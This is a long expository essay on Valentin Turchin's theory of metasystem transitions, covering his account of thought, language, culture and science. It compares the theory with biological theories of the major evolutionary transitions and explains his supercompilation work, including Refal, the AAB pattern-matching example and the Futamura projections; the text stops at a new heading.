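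In the dialogue, Turchin said that a dog tests its associations by trial and error in real life, where a bad one may kill it, whereas a person can test them in the imagination, which is faster and safer. He limited the claim to combining existing representations because he doubted that anyone could imagine something not assembled from pieces of experience.

Turchin derived much of human psychology from this step. People can make plans that go against their instincts. They learn without rewards because forming a new model is itself pleasant, and they get bored when they have nothing to form one from. A joke is funny while the connection it depends on is new to the listener. Both the funny and the beautiful lie on the border between the commonplace and the unintelligible. Even a kitten playing with paper shows the beginnings of imagination, because it knows the paper is not food but treats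 it partly as prey.

The formula does not establish these attractive suggestions, since a short computer program can carry out the search above without feeling bored or amused. Turchin himself called his theory of emotions "home-made".

### Language and culture

Turchin considered naming the simplest case of control of associating. A hunter might call a lion "rrrrr" because of its roar, but nobody would mistake the word for the animal, and later speakers can still use the name after forgetting the resemblance. Language begins as a means of communication and then also becomes material for building models, a use Turchin thought more important.

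Turchin imagined a scout called Uu watching a cave that his enemies are using. Uu bends a finger whenever a man goes in and straightens one whenever a man comes out. If three men are inside, M(W₁) is three bent fingers. When one leaves, Uu straightens a finger, which is the operation F, and the two fingers still bent match the two men still inside. Uu could track numbers this small without his fingers, but if 25 men go in and 13 come out, his brain has no ready-made model, and he needs fingers, pebbles or numerals. Turchin therefore called language a continuation of the brain, just as a tool is a continuation of the hand.

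Other people can share and improve such a model, which no one can do directly with the contents of someone else's brain. Language thus becomes a common extension of all the brains in a society and preserves what earlier generations learned. It also lets people think about themselves, because a person with a name can appear in sentences as an object of study. Turchin compared the brain and language to two mirrors that reflect each other.

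The last formula in the series, control of thinking = culture, refers to how a society shapes its members' ideas. The sceptic in the dialogue objects that culture includes much more. Turchin partly agrees and says he does not know how to separate the part of culture that controls thinking from the rest, since even the way people learn to lace their boots affects how they think about boots.

Joslyn raised a more serious difficulty in his review of the 1977 book. A new level is supposed to appear after the systems it controls, but human thought and culture almost certainly arose together, and other primates may already have had a rudimentary culture. Turchin could have answered that, under his law of branching growth, a controller and the level below it develop together. But that would not explain how apes could have culture without human-like thought, and field researchers have since described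 many local traditions among chimpanzees.

### The stairway effect in tools and production

Turchin argued that once people could make tools, technology could advance by one metasystem transition after another. This was his main example of the stairway effect, which he named after a baby who can climb every step of a huge staircase once it is big enough to climb the first. Someone makes tool B to work on material A, then tool C to make better versions of B, and then tool D to improve C. Each tool in turn becomes an object of work, while the principle of making tools stays the same.

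Turchin saw the history of production as a staircase of this kind. Composite tools, such as a spear with a stone point, followed simple stone ones. Farming and herding brought plants and animals under human control, and metalworking let people produce the materials for their tools instead of finding them. Engines then replaced muscles, and in Turchin's time computers were beginning to control the engines. He called the last three periods the ages of materials, energy and information, and compared them to the growth of tissue, muscles and nerves in an animal.

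Some of these steps fit his definition much better than others. Farmers control the reproduction of their crops, and a computer can control an engine, but neither part of a spear controls the other. Turchin counted the spear because its maker joins two subsystems into one system, but that is not enough under his definition. He also treated composite tools as the main sign of modern humans' arrival, about 40,000 years ago, but archaeologists now know that Neanderthals attached stone points to shafts long before that.

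### Science and the control of science

In the final chapter of the book, Turchin continued the series past culture. He described how culture gives rise to critical thinking, in which people examine their own ways of thinking, and then to modern science. He ranked science highest because it builds models in mathematics and other sign systems that no individual could have without a culture, and because these models greatly increase human power over nature. He compared science to the growing tip of a tree, and inventions such as electric motors and aeroplanes to leaves that soon take a standard form while the tip keeps growing.

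By the 1960s, Turchin thought, science had become too large to develop by habit. In 1966 publishers produced about 30,000 scientific periodicals. Six million articles had been published, and the total was growing by half a million a year, so scientists had to choose between reading and working. American estimates suggested that between 10 and 20 per cent of research and development was avoidable, because someone had already done similar work. In the Soviet Union, the share of applications for certificates on coal-cutting machinery that examiners rejected as repetitions rose from 40 per cent in 1946 to 85 per cent in 1961.

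The next metasystem transition would therefore be scientific control of science. One part was metascience, a set of principles for choosing between research plans. Turchin believed it would require a completely formal scientific language that machines could use. The other part was the study of science as a social activity. Since science, industry and politics were growing into one system, he concluded that this second part could not succeed without scientific control of all of society. The highest level in his hierarchy therefore depends on the choice of a society's ultimate goal, which he held that science cannot make.

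Turchin's ranking of science is hard to justify by his own idea of control. Science changes what people are able to do, but governments and companies decide much of what scientists study, and Turchin's own dismissal showed how easily a state could exclude a scientist. His demand for complete formalization was also too strict. He thought machines could not satisfactorily select and process scientific information without it, but language models now search and summarize papers written in ordinary prose.

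### The forecast of about 1970

Turchin estimated that population, production and science were growing at rates in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. He called this healthy, because in an evolving animal the muscles grow faster than the body and the brain faster than the muscles. With population growing at about 2 per cent a year, the ratio implies 8 per cent for science, or a doubling every nine years. This roughly matches his figures for scientific workers, whose numbers doubled every 7 years in the Soviet Union, every 10 in the United States and every 15 in Western Europe. It matches his figure for journal articles less well, since they doubled every 12 to 15 years, or grew by only about 5 or 6 per cent a year.

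Read as a forecast, Turchin's figures have been right about the order of the growth rates but wrong about their size. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent in the late 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. Output has grown by roughly 3 per cent a year and the number of scientific papers by 4 or 5, so the ratio is now closer to 1 : 3 : 5. At Turchin's doubling times, the half million articles a year of the mid-1960s would have grown to between 6 and 13 million by 2022. The main indexes counted a little over 3 million, though they do not cover everything. The Soviet trend reversed, and the number of researchers in Russia roughly halved during the 1990s.

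Turchin did expect a slowdown. When he wrote, scientific workers made up between 0.5 and 1 per cent of people in highly developed countries, and he reported that a final share above 25 per cent was considered improbable. Researchers are now about 1 or 2 per cent of the workforce even in the countries with the most research, so that limit remains untested.

### Whether the sequence was fitted to history

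Turchin claimed that each stage in the evolution of the nervous system "follows inevitably from the basic law of evolution", by which he meant variation and selection. He explained why each new level would help an animal survive, but a step can be useful without being inevitable. Most lineages never took the later steps and are still flourishing.

The formula alone does not produce the sequence. "Control of reflexes" describes sleep, which suppresses many reflexes, and learning equally well. Turchin chose learning because it was a step toward human beings, and he was fairly open about this. He began his chapter on thought by writing that "the logic of our narrative" compelled him to connect thought with the next metasystem transition.

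He also adjusted the number of levels. In the dialogue he says that complex nerve nets probably arose through several transitions, which he combines into one. *Irritability* (Turchin, 1991) starts the sequence with a single step from primitive plants to the hydra and leaves out control of position. More damagingly, he suggested in the 1977 book that any qualitative change results from a metasystem transition at some level. If so, no newly evolved ability could count against the theory. The charge that he fitted the sequence to known history therefore seems largely correct.

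Even the order of the levels is partly a matter of definition. If thinking means control of associating, no animal could think without being able to associate, so the absence of such animals is not evidence for the order. Turchin's claims could be proved wrong only where he said which animals had reached which level, and there he protected them from counterexamples. When the sceptic starts to describe a clever dog, Turchin replies that he means a "schematic dog". When the sceptic mentions chimpanzees that prepare sticks as tools, he answers that he would call a chimpanzee that could make a stone axe a primitive man. A few years earlier, the archaeologist Nicholas Toth and his colleagues had taught a bonobo named Kanzi to strike sharp flakes from stones and cut cord with them. A flake is not an axe, but by Turchin's reasoning an ape that did make an axe would be reclassified as a primitive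 man instead of counting as evidence against his boundary.

### Present knowledge of nervous systems

Several of Turchin's placements were wrong. The hydra has a nerve net, not just direct links between receptors and effectors. Researchers have trained box jellyfish, which belong to the same broad group, to avoid obstacles after bumping into them. This is associating, two levels above where he placed the group. He described the ant's programmes as fixed at birth, but ants learn routes, and bees learn which scents lead to sugar. *Paper Wasps Form Abstract Concept of 'Same and Different'* (Weise et al., 2022) reports an even more advanced ability in an insect.

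The boundary between animals and people has also become less clear. Before a rat chooses a path in a maze, cells in its brain can fire in the same order as they would if it were running one of the possible routes, which looks much like Turchin's search from A to Z. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools. Humans still do far more of both than any other animal, and no other animal has language like theirs, so Turchin was right about the size of the gap. But the gap looks more like a large difference of degree in several abilities than the appearance of one new controller.

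The hydra, the ant, the dog and the human being are also not successive stages, because all four lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since their common ancestor, and advanced learning arose separately in insects, octopuses and vertebrates. Turchin's levels are more useful as a classification of what nervous systems do than as a history of how they developed. Some modern work takes a similar approach. *How higher goals are constructed and collapse under stress* (Goekoop and de Kleijn, 2021), for example, analyses human behaviour in terms of hierarchical control systems and hierarchies of goals.

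Turchin and Joslyn wanted to use the levels for more than classification, and wrote on Principia Cybernetica Web that metasystem transitions provide "a kind of objective quantitative measure of evolution" and distinguish progress from regress. But counting levels would require a rule for when two transitions count as one, and Turchin had none. Another measure of complexity would not settle the matter, since researchers have long disagreed about how to define complexity, as *Explaining Complexity* points out. When the sceptic objects that "progress" is a value judgement, Turchin concedes that he uses the word because the emergence of human beings is good in his system of values. Natural selection does not favour organisms according to those values. Tapeworms, for example, have lost the gut their ancestors had, yet there are thousands of tapeworm species.

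## Metasystem transitions and the major transitions in evolution

Turchin ranked animals by how they control their behaviour, whereas biologists who study the growth of complexity have mostly started from reproduction. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, which shaped most later research on the subject. They wanted to know how units that once reproduced on their own came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. The distant ancestors of a liver cell, for example, were free-living cells that reproduced by dividing, but a liver cell's genes now reach the next generation only through copies in the body's eggs or sperm.

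### What makes a transition major

Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, revised the framework but kept its three main features: formerly independent units come to reproduce together, the parts divide the labour so that the whole can do what the same number of separate units could not, and a new way of storing or passing on information appears. He did not expect these features to be equally important in every transition.

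In animals, the new kind of inheritance operates inside the body. Nearly all of an animal's cells have the same genes, yet a dividing liver cell produces more liver cells, because chemical marks on its DNA pass to the daughter cells and keep the same genes active. Without such marks, a body could not maintain different tissues. Szathmáry calls heredity limited if it can transmit only a few types, and unlimited if the possible types far outnumber all the individuals that have ever lived. An RNA strand of 100 units, each of four possible kinds, has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰. He also counts human language as an unlimited system of inheritance.

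Following the biologist Andrew Bourke, Szathmáry divides each transition into the formation, maintenance and transformation of a larger unit. In the transition to multicellular life, cells first clumped together because size was an advantage. Programmed control of cell division followed, and then the early separation of reproductive cells from the rest of the body. The first clumps were a problem for Turchin's definition, but in this scheme they belong to the formation phase whether or not anything controlled them.

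The biologist David Queller distinguished fraternal transitions, in which like units join, such as cells descended from one egg, from egalitarian transitions, in which unlike units join and each must keep reproducing its own kind. Complex cells arose through an egalitarian transition, when one microbe took in another whose descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Turchin's definition starts with copies of one system, so it covers egalitarian transitions only with Sharov's amendment for dissimilar organisms.

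### The two lists compared

The 1995 book listed eight transitions, which *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives in order. Szathmáry's revision has seven. Turchin and his colleagues drew up a much longer history, which Principia Cybernetica's *The History of Evolution* divides into prebiotic, biological, cognitive and social tracks.

| Step | 1995 list | 2015 list | Turchin and his project |
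|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms and molecules | No | No | Yes |
| First cells | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genes joined in chromosomes | Yes | Part of the first cells | No separate step |
| DNA, proteins and the genetic code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complex cells (eukaryotes) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plastids, which capture light in plant cells | No | Yes | No |
| Sex | Yes | Part of complex cells | In the project's history, not in Turchin's six steps |
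| Many-celled bodies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insect colonies | Yes | Yes | Turchin said no |
| Movement, reflexes and learning | No | No | Yes |
| Thinking | No | No | Yes |
| Human society | Yes, with language | Yes, with language | Yes, as culture |

The largest difference concerns the nervous system, which takes up most of Turchin's sequence but is absent from both biological lists. A dog that can learn still reproduces as its ancestors did, so learning creates no new reproducing unit. In an essay that shares the 1995 book's title, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha similarly argues that organs and tissues are not levels in this hierarchy, because they never lived on their own and arose only as the parts of an existing body became different from one another. The same is true of the layers of nerve cells in Turchin's levels of control.

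Szathmáry suggests that the nervous system may still count as a "filial" transition, in which a new process of variation and selection starts inside an organism, and he regards such transitions as a major unsolved issue. Turchin's account of thought as trial and error in the imagination fits this description quite well. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023) extends the framework to cognition and emphasizes changes that alter what can evolve later. A new level of control might have that effect, but so might other changes in how a brain works.

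Maynard Smith and Szathmáry originally included sex in their list of major transitions, since an organism that could once reproduce alone now needed a partner. Szathmáry removed it in 2015 because mating pairs do not become parts of anything larger and do not give birth to mating pairs. These objections do not affect Heylighen's earlier argument, in *Sexuality as a Metasystem Transition* (1994), that sex is a metasystem transition because it constrains genetic change. Heylighen argued that sex produces variety with less danger than random mutation because it recombines two sets of genes that have each already kept an organism alive.

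Turchin explained how a controller could benefit the whole, but not why parts that could do better for themselves would continue to cooperate. Chromosomes are the clearest example of this gap. No gene on a chromosome commands the others, so a theory of control has no obvious reason to treat chromosomes as a level. Biologists care about them because a cell copies all the genes on a chromosome together, which stops one gene from multiplying at the expense of the rest.

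### Why selfish parts cooperate

In evolutionary biology, a gene or cell is "selfish" if it multiplies at the expense of others. The word implies no motive. A free rider is a group member that benefits from cooperation without contributing to it.

Suppose ten members of a group may each pay 1 into a pool, which then triples and goes in equal shares to all ten, including those who paid nothing. If everyone pays, the pool grows from 10 to 30, and each member gets back 3 and is 2 better off. But each unit a member pays in returns only 3/10 = 0.3 to that member, a loss of 0.7. If *k* of the other nine members pay, the results for the tenth are:

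- paying: 0.3(*k* + 1) − 1
- not paying: 0.3*k*

Not paying is always better by 0.7. If the other nine all pay, for example, the tenth gains 2 by paying and 2.7 by not paying. If all ten follow this reasoning, nobody pays and nobody gains anything.

A fine F for not paying changes the second result to 0.3*k* − F, so paying is better if F is more than 0.7. If the group catches only half of its free riders, the fine has to be more than 1.4. Larger groups need larger fines. With 100 members, each unit returns only 0.03 to the payer, so the fine has to be more than 0.97 even if every free rider is caught. Enforcement can be worth as much as 20 in total to the original ten members, because that is what they gain when everyone pays. But they all benefit from enforcement too, so each would prefer the others to pay for it.

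Kinship can have the same effect as a fine. In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton showed that selection can favour helping relatives if the benefit to them, multiplied by their relatedness *r*, exceeds the helper's loss. In the pool, a payer loses 0.7 and the other nine gain a total of 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. If these numbers represent offspring, selection favours paying when 2.7*r* > 0.7, or when *r* is above about 0.26. Full siblings (*r* = 0.5) would therefore pay, while half-siblings (*r* = 0.25) would narrowly miss the threshold.

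### How organisms suppress conflict

Most animals start life as a single fertilized egg. This bottleneck makes the body's cells almost genetically identical, with relatedness *r* close to 1, so a liver cell that works for the body helps pass on copies of its own genes through the eggs or sperm. The bottleneck also limits the effect of harmful mutations. A body cell that starts to multiply in a way that harms the body can cause cancer, but the cancer normally dies with the body, and the next generation starts from one cell.

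The partners in an egalitarian transition are of different kinds, so they can't rely on kinship. According to Szathmáry, fairness in reproduction mainly controls their conflicts. In the first cells, genes may have competed with one another even though they depended on the same cell. Suppose a cell needs genes A and B to grow, but A copies itself faster. A will gradually crowd out B inside each cell. But when cells divide, chance gives some daughters a better balance of the two, and these daughters grow and divide sooner. Selection between cells can therefore preserve B even though selection within them works against it. In the model Szathmáry developed with colleagues, this works because each cell has few genes, only one parent and no exchange of genes with other cells.

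Linking A and B on a chromosome stops them from competing and prevents accidental losses. If a cell has three separate copies of B, and each goes to either daughter at random, a given daughter has a one in eight chance of getting none. With A and B on the same chromosome, a daughter that gets one also gets the other.

Policing can restrain members that are still able to cheat. Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, describe how this probably worked in early ant colonies. Each worker would have gained by laying her own eggs, but also by keeping her sisters sterile. Workers could do this by spreading a fertility-suppressing chemical from the queen and by eating any eggs their sisters laid. Once sterility was reliable, selection could act mainly on whole colonies, and specialized workers and soldiers could evolve.

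*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023) defines an individual partly by its low internal conflict and also requires its parts to pursue common reproductive goals. Turchin's army would not meet the second requirement even with perfect discipline, because soldiers have their own families and so do not share reproductive goals.

### Heylighen and Campbell on human society

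Heylighen and Campbell brought this problem into metasystem transition theory in the *World Futures* special issue. They pointed out that similar systems usually need the same resources and so tend to compete. Trees in a forest grow taller to avoid one another's shade, but on average they get no more light and become easier for the wind to blow down. This is a difficulty for Turchin's theory, because his transitions start with copies of one system, which are often rivals. The transitions to learning and thought did not face this obstacle, because nerve cells already depended on a single body.

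Selection also usually works faster on individuals than on groups. If each of ten members can behave in two ways, an individual has two possibilities to try, but the group has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Free riders are therefore likely to undermine a cooperative arrangement before selection between groups can improve it. Heylighen and Campbell's solution was a "shared control" that guides all the members and cannot vary independently in each. In bodies and insect colonies, shared genes provide most of this control.

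Heylighen and Campbell explained human cooperation through shared culture. If people tend to adopt the majority view around them, differences within a group shrink and small differences between groups grow. Groups whose beliefs encourage cooperation can then outcompete others. Members who can rely on one another can also specialize, but specialization makes them more dependent on one another and increases the need for control. They saw this feedback as an example of Turchin's branching growth.

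Human integration remains weak, they argued, because people who cooperate still compete to have and support children of their own. Societies use four main controls to limit this conflict, and each has serious weaknesses:

- **Mutual monitoring:** people watch and punish one another, which works best in groups small enough for everyone to meet.
- **Internalized restraint:** morals and religion work without supervision, but lose force as beliefs diverge.
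- **Law:** rules can cover large populations, but no state can put a police officer next to every citizen, and people look for loopholes.
- **Markets:** prices coordinate supply and demand without a central authority, but trade needs law to enforce contracts, and speculation can run out of control.

The four may also make incompatible demands on the same person, as when a factory worker knows that a colleague is doing poor work. The firm wants to know, but loyalty within the work group favours covering it up. Heylighen and Campbell used the same loyalty to explain why colleagues ostracize scientists who report fraud.

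Heylighen and Campbell were also concerned about people in central positions. In experiments that began around 1950, groups of five received a few playing cards each and had to find the best poker hand among them. Groups in which everyone communicated through one central person did best, even when that person was the least able of the five. A coordinator can therefore be so useful that a group benefits even if the coordinator takes an excessive share. Their examples of such excess were the special shops of Soviet officials and the pay of American chief executives.

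They also held that selection favours cooperation within groups because groups compete with each other. A world society would have no rival, so they doubted Turchin's prediction that nations would inevitably unite under one government. They rejected his view of society as a super-organism, although they acknowledged his efforts to separate it from totalitarianism.

This is a convincing criticism of Turchin's analogy between people and cells, but the paper makes the meaning of control even less clear. Powers had argued that societies have no control systems because they lack a unified goal or perception. Heylighen and Campbell answered him by counting as control any constraint that makes people act more for the benefit of their group. Prices and gossip can meet that definition without having anything like a thermostat's setting.

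Their account also leaves open why a controller would enforce cooperation. *Evolutionary Transitions*, Heylighen's later review of books on the subject, describes an answer from the Australian writer John Stewart. A controller may take over a group for selfish reasons and still make it more productive, as a farmer does with crops. In the pool example, a chief who forced all ten members to pay could keep 10 of the 30 units and leave each member with a net gain of 1. The chief could also keep 25 and leave them worse off than without the pool, so Stewart's mechanism does not guarantee that members benefit.

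### Contact between the two theories

Leading biologists seem to have made almost no use of Turchin's work. Heylighen wrote in the same review that Turchin's 1977 book had been "largely ignored" and that researchers on evolutionary levels hardly cited one another. In his 2015 survey, Szathmáry credits several earlier biologists with opening up the field but does not mention Turchin. The biologist Alexei Sharov adopted Turchin's idea and added that a transition succeeds only if cooperation between the parts is evolutionarily stable.

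Turchin's followers paid more attention to the biologists. Heylighen and Campbell drew on Leo Buss's 1987 book about conflict between cells. The page *Biological Evolution* (Joslyn and Heylighen 1992, updated August 1995) referred readers to Maynard Smith and Szathmáry for a detailed treatment. Heylighen excused Turchin's silence about cooperation because Turchin wrote before the great debates over sociobiology. That is partly fair, but Hamilton had published his theory of kinship six years before Turchin wrote the book.

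### Criticisms of the biological framework

Critics have long complained that the major transitions are too varied to form one category. The original framework defined them both by new reproducing units and by new ways of handling information, which lets authors include almost any event they think important. Okasha would count only the joining of free-living units, which would remove the genetic code, sex and language from the list. Szathmáry defends using both criteria because new units often depend on new kinds of inheritance. Turchin's theory has the same problem to a greater degree, since his broad sense of control includes even crystals.

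Human society is a particularly doubtful case. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) notes that it fails the test of free-living units becoming parts of a higher-level individual. Szathmáry accepts that human groups are not individuals as bodies and beehives are, but keeps them on his list because of language and large-scale cooperation among people who are not kin. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023), which he co-wrote with Carmel, Shavit and others, still describes the possibility of a higher human individual as controversial. These doubts count against Turchin's confidence that such integration is the next stage of evolution.

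It is also unclear whether evolution tends to produce transitions. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995) wrote that there was no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex. Life started near the minimum possible complexity, so even random changes would have raised the average. Okasha notes that multicellular life arose at least sixteen times, which may suggest a tendency, but most bacterial lineages have never made such a transition. He adds that almost any trend fits either view if one can appeal to unseen obstacles. This objection is a bigger problem for Turchin, who considered his stages inevitable, than for the biologists.

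A general theory may also explain too little. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* (2022) argues that there is no coherent theory of the major transitions and proposes treating them as phase transitions in the physical sense. Okasha warns that even correct general principles may not explain how the first cells formed their compartments, or in what order the steps occurred. Turchin's theory is more general still and gives even less of this detail.

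Okasha's last warning concerns models of cooperation, in which some researchers have called any substance that microbes release a "public good" without checking that making it puts the producer at any disadvantage or helps others. This criticism applies to Heylighen and Campbell's broad claims about free riders, but not to Turchin, who had no such model. Szathmáry points out that cooperation can be stable without punishment if it brings a benefit only when enough individuals take part, as when early humans drove predators away from a carcass. Suppose the pool gives everyone 3 if at least six members contribute, and nothing otherwise. When exactly six contribute, each gains 2 and would lose that gain by stopping, so all six have a reason to continue without any fine.

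## Supercompilation and programs that transform themselves

As a programmer, Turchin could try to produce metasystem transitions on a computer. His computing examples begin with the mechanical calculator, whose top level of control is the execution of the four arithmetic operations. In a stored-program computer, a program controls these operations and is stored in memory with the numbers. Principia Cybernetica Web credits this idea to the mathematician John von Neumann. A translator for a language such as Fortran adds a third level, because it writes the program that controls the operations. Turchin and Joslyn don't count the human user as a level, since they assume there is always one at the top.

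A program in memory is data, so another program can read it and write a better one. Turchin's method of doing this, supercompilation, follows all the possible runs of a program and builds a new program from them. In *Why are partial evaluation and supercompilation still not widely used in practice* (2022), Andrei Klimov dates Turchin's first seminars on the method to 1974 and 1975. Klimov himself worked on supercompilers at the institute where Turchin had created Refal.

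Turchin, who wanted more than faster programs, argued in *Program transformation with metasystem transitions* (1993) that mechanical intelligence would require repeated metasystem transitions inside the machine. A supercompiler is itself a program, so in principle it could process its own text and then the result.

### Refal

Turchin designed Refal to make such transitions easy to write down and repeat. A Refal program is an ordered list of rules, each with a pattern on the left and a replacement on the right. The machine finds the first rule whose pattern fits, makes the replacement, and continues until no function calls remain. In simplified notation, two rules are enough to reverse a string:

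- reverse(s e) = reverse(e) s
- reverse( ) = nothing

Here s stands for one symbol and e for a string of any length. Given TAR, the machine produces reverse(AR) T, then reverse(R) AT, then reverse( ) RAT, and finally RAT. The machine only matches and replaces, and it makes no hidden changes to variables, so another program can trace the calculation fairly easily.

A program that processes other programs has to keep its own variables separate from the variables in the text it processes. Refal does this by encoding the variable e₁ as the ordinary symbols \*E1. Because the asterisk now marks encoded symbols, an asterisk in the original text must be encoded as \*V.

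Turchin (1986) proved in *The Concept of a Supercompiler* that no such code can leave all ordinary data unchanged. If one did, it would leave the code for a variable x unchanged, because that code is itself ordinary data. Then x and its code would both be coded the same way, and nobody could tell which was meant. As a result, each further level of programs about programs makes the text slightly longer. For example, \*E1 becomes \*VE1, then \*VVE1.

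### Driving, folding and generalization

The simplest use of a supercompiler is partial evaluation, which adapts a program to an input that is known in advance. Mazeppa, a recent supercompiler, can take a general program for raising a number a to a power, together with the exponent 7, and produce

b = a × a × a; result = a × b × b

The new program needs four multiplications. The original also had to test repeatedly whether the exponent was odd, even or zero, but the supercompiler has already done those tests.

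Supercompilation can also restructure a program when none of its inputs are known. Turchin formed the name from "supervise" and "compile". Most program transformers apply rewriting rules to the text of a program. A supercompiler instead runs the program on partly unknown input, records what happens, writes a new program from the record and discards the old one.

Running a program on unknown input is called driving. Suppose one function, Fa, changes every A in a string to B, and another, Fb, changes every B to C. The program Fb(Fa(x)) applies both, so it turns CAB into CBB and then into CCC, in two passes. To drive it, the supercompiler splits x into cases. If x is an A followed by some string e, the run goes as follows:

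Fb(Fa(A e)) → Fb(B Fa(e)) → C Fb(Fa(e))

Each of these expressions is a configuration, which describes a set of possible states of the machine. The supercompiler arranges the configurations in a graph, with arrows for the steps between them. Where the run can branch, each arrow is labeled with a condition.

The last configuration above contains Fb(Fa(e)), which is the starting configuration with e in place of x. The supercompiler therefore draws an arrow back to the start instead of continuing, a step called folding. The other cases work in the same way. If F is the name of the starting configuration, the finished graph gives a new program:

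- F(A e) = C F(e)
- F(B e) = C F(e)
- F(s e) = s F(e), for any other symbol s
- F( ) = nothing

It makes one pass through the string instead of two.

Folding fails if the configurations keep growing. In his 1993 paper, Turchin considered a version of this program in which the function that replaces the A's collects its output in a separate variable. Driving it produces one configuration with an empty output, then one with B, then BB, and so on forever. The supercompiler has to generalize, which means replacing the growing string with a variable y that can stand for any string. The graph can then close, but the supercompiler has lost the information that y contains only B's, and the program it produces still makes two passes, like the original.

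A supercompiler therefore needs a test for when to stop driving. Glück and Sørensen, in *A Roadmap to Metacomputation by Supercompilation*, use one called homeomorphic embedding. One expression is embedded in another if deleting parts of the larger one leaves the smaller. For example, c(b) is embedded in c(a(b)), because deleting a leaves c(b). Before each step, the supercompiler compares the newest configuration with those that led to it:

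1. If none of the earlier configurations is embedded in it, driving continues.
2. If one is, and the new configuration is a special case of it, the supercompiler folds.
3. Otherwise, it generalizes the two or splits the new one into smaller parts.

The mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved that in any infinite sequence of such expressions, an earlier one is embedded in a later one, so the test must eventually stop any endless growth. It sometimes also stops driving that would have ended by itself, and the supercompiler then misses a possible improvement. According to Klimov, Turchin adopted this test only in the early 1990s.

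Turchin compared supercompilation to science, in which people observe events, generalize and build a self-contained model. The comparison makes the supercompiler sound more capable than it is, because a scientist has to guess the laws behind the observations, while a supercompiler starts with the laws, which are the rules of the program.

Supercompilation has an important advantage in reliability because Turchin separated the driving procedure, which is short and rarely needs changing, from the strategy that decides when to fold or generalize. If the driving procedure is correct, a bad strategy can produce a slow program but not a wrong one. The one exception is that the new program may return an answer where the original would have run forever. *Positive Supercompilation for a Higher-Order Call-By-Value Language* (2010) describes this as a problem with earlier methods.

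### The search for AAB

Searching for a word in a text became the standard test of program transformers. A simple program places the pattern AAB at the beginning of the text and compares it one character at a time. If a character differs, the program moves the pattern one place to the right and starts again. This wastes work, because after finding AA followed by something other than B, the program checks again whether the second character is an A.

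In 1977 Donald Knuth, James Morris and Vaughan Pratt published an algorithm that avoids these repeated comparisons. *A positive supercompiler* (Sørensen, Glück and Jones, 1996) examines whether program transformers can get the same effect automatically from the simple program and a fixed pattern.

At any moment the simple program holds the part of the pattern still to match, the unread text, and the text to which it will return after a failure. The starting configuration is

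AAB · u · u

where u is an unknown text. If u is empty, the search has failed. Otherwise, driving splits u into its first character and the rest, and considers what happens if the first character is an A. The pattern left to match is now AB. The important step is that the supercompiler also writes the A into the text saved for a restart. If the next character is an A as well, the configuration becomes

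B · u · AAu

where u now stands for whatever text remains unread. Suppose the next character, r, is not a B. The simple program drops the first A from the saved text and begins again with the text A r u. Its next comparison is between A and A, which the supercompiler can carry out immediately, since it doesn't depend on any unknown. The comparison after that is between A and r, which has to stay in the new program. If r is an A, the result is B · u · AAu again, so the supercompiler folds. If r is neither A nor B, no match can begin at or before r, and the search returns to its starting configuration.

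The finished graph has three configurations that read a character:

| Configuration | Next character is A | Next character is B | Any other character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: AAB · u · u | Go to "after A" | Stay at start | Stay at start |
| After A: AB · u · Au | Go to "after AA" | Go to start | Go to start |
| After AA: B · u · AAu | Stay at "after AA" | Pattern found | Go to start |

The new program never goes back in the text. In AAAAAB, for example, the simple program tries four starting places and makes three comparisons at each, or 12 in total. The new program makes one comparison for each of the first two characters, two for each of the next three (it tests for B, then for A), and one for the final B, or 9 in total.

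The saving grows with the length of the pattern. If the pattern is ten A's and a B, and the text is a hundred A's and a B, the simple program tries 91 starting places with 11 comparisons each, or 1,001 in total. The new program needs 10 + (90 × 2) + 1 = 191.

Sørensen and colleagues' supercompiler is called "positive" because it records when a character equals A but not when it differs. Its output therefore sometimes tests the same character for A twice, but the number of comparisons stays within a fixed multiple of the text's length, whatever the pattern. Turchin's full supercompiler also records the negative results and removes the repeated tests. Ordinary partial evaluation passes on the values of known inputs but not the results of comparisons, so it fails unless a person first rewrites the simple program. *On Specialization of a Program Model of Naive Pattern Matching in Strings* (2021)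 proves that automatic specialization of this kind succeeds for every pattern.

Turchin wrote that supercompilation "is creation of algorithms". The new matcher is the best evidence for his claim, because it has a structure that nobody wrote into the original. But the supercompiler has to run again for each new pattern. It does not produce the general method of Knuth, Morris and Pratt, which accepts any pattern and preprocesses it quickly.

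### The Futamura projections

A supercompiler can also produce translators for programming languages. An interpreter reads a program and carries out its instructions one by one. It is usually fairly easy to write but slow to run, because it has to decode the instructions on every run. A compiler is harder to write, but it translates the whole program once into a form that runs quickly.

Let spec be a program that specializes others. Given a program with two inputs, and a value for one of them, it produces a faster program that needs only the other. Let int be an interpreter, whose two inputs are a program, prog, and the data for that program. In 1971 the Japanese computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura pointed out that

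spec(int, prog) = target

where target is a version of prog that no longer needs the interpreter. The specializer has done the work of a compiler. But spec is itself a program with two inputs, so it can process its own text:

spec(spec, int) = compiler

The result accepts any prog and returns its translation. Repeating the step gives

spec(spec, spec) = compiler generator

which accepts any interpreter and returns a compiler for that language.

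For example, specializing the power program to the exponent 7 gives the formula with four multiplications. Specializing spec to the power program gives a generator that takes an exponent and writes the corresponding formula. Specializing spec to itself gives a program that can make such a generator from any program with two inputs.

Turchin acknowledged Futamura's priority and said he had rediscovered the idea independently several years later, while working on Refal. This is believable, because Klimov says the Moscow group first heard of Futamura's work in about 1980, and Turchin had published three equivalent schemes in 1977. They seem to have appeared in a Russian book on Refal that named no authors. Turchin later listed seven authors, including himself and Klimov. He had been barred from employment for about three years when the book came out, which may explain the missing names.

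### Programs stacked on programs

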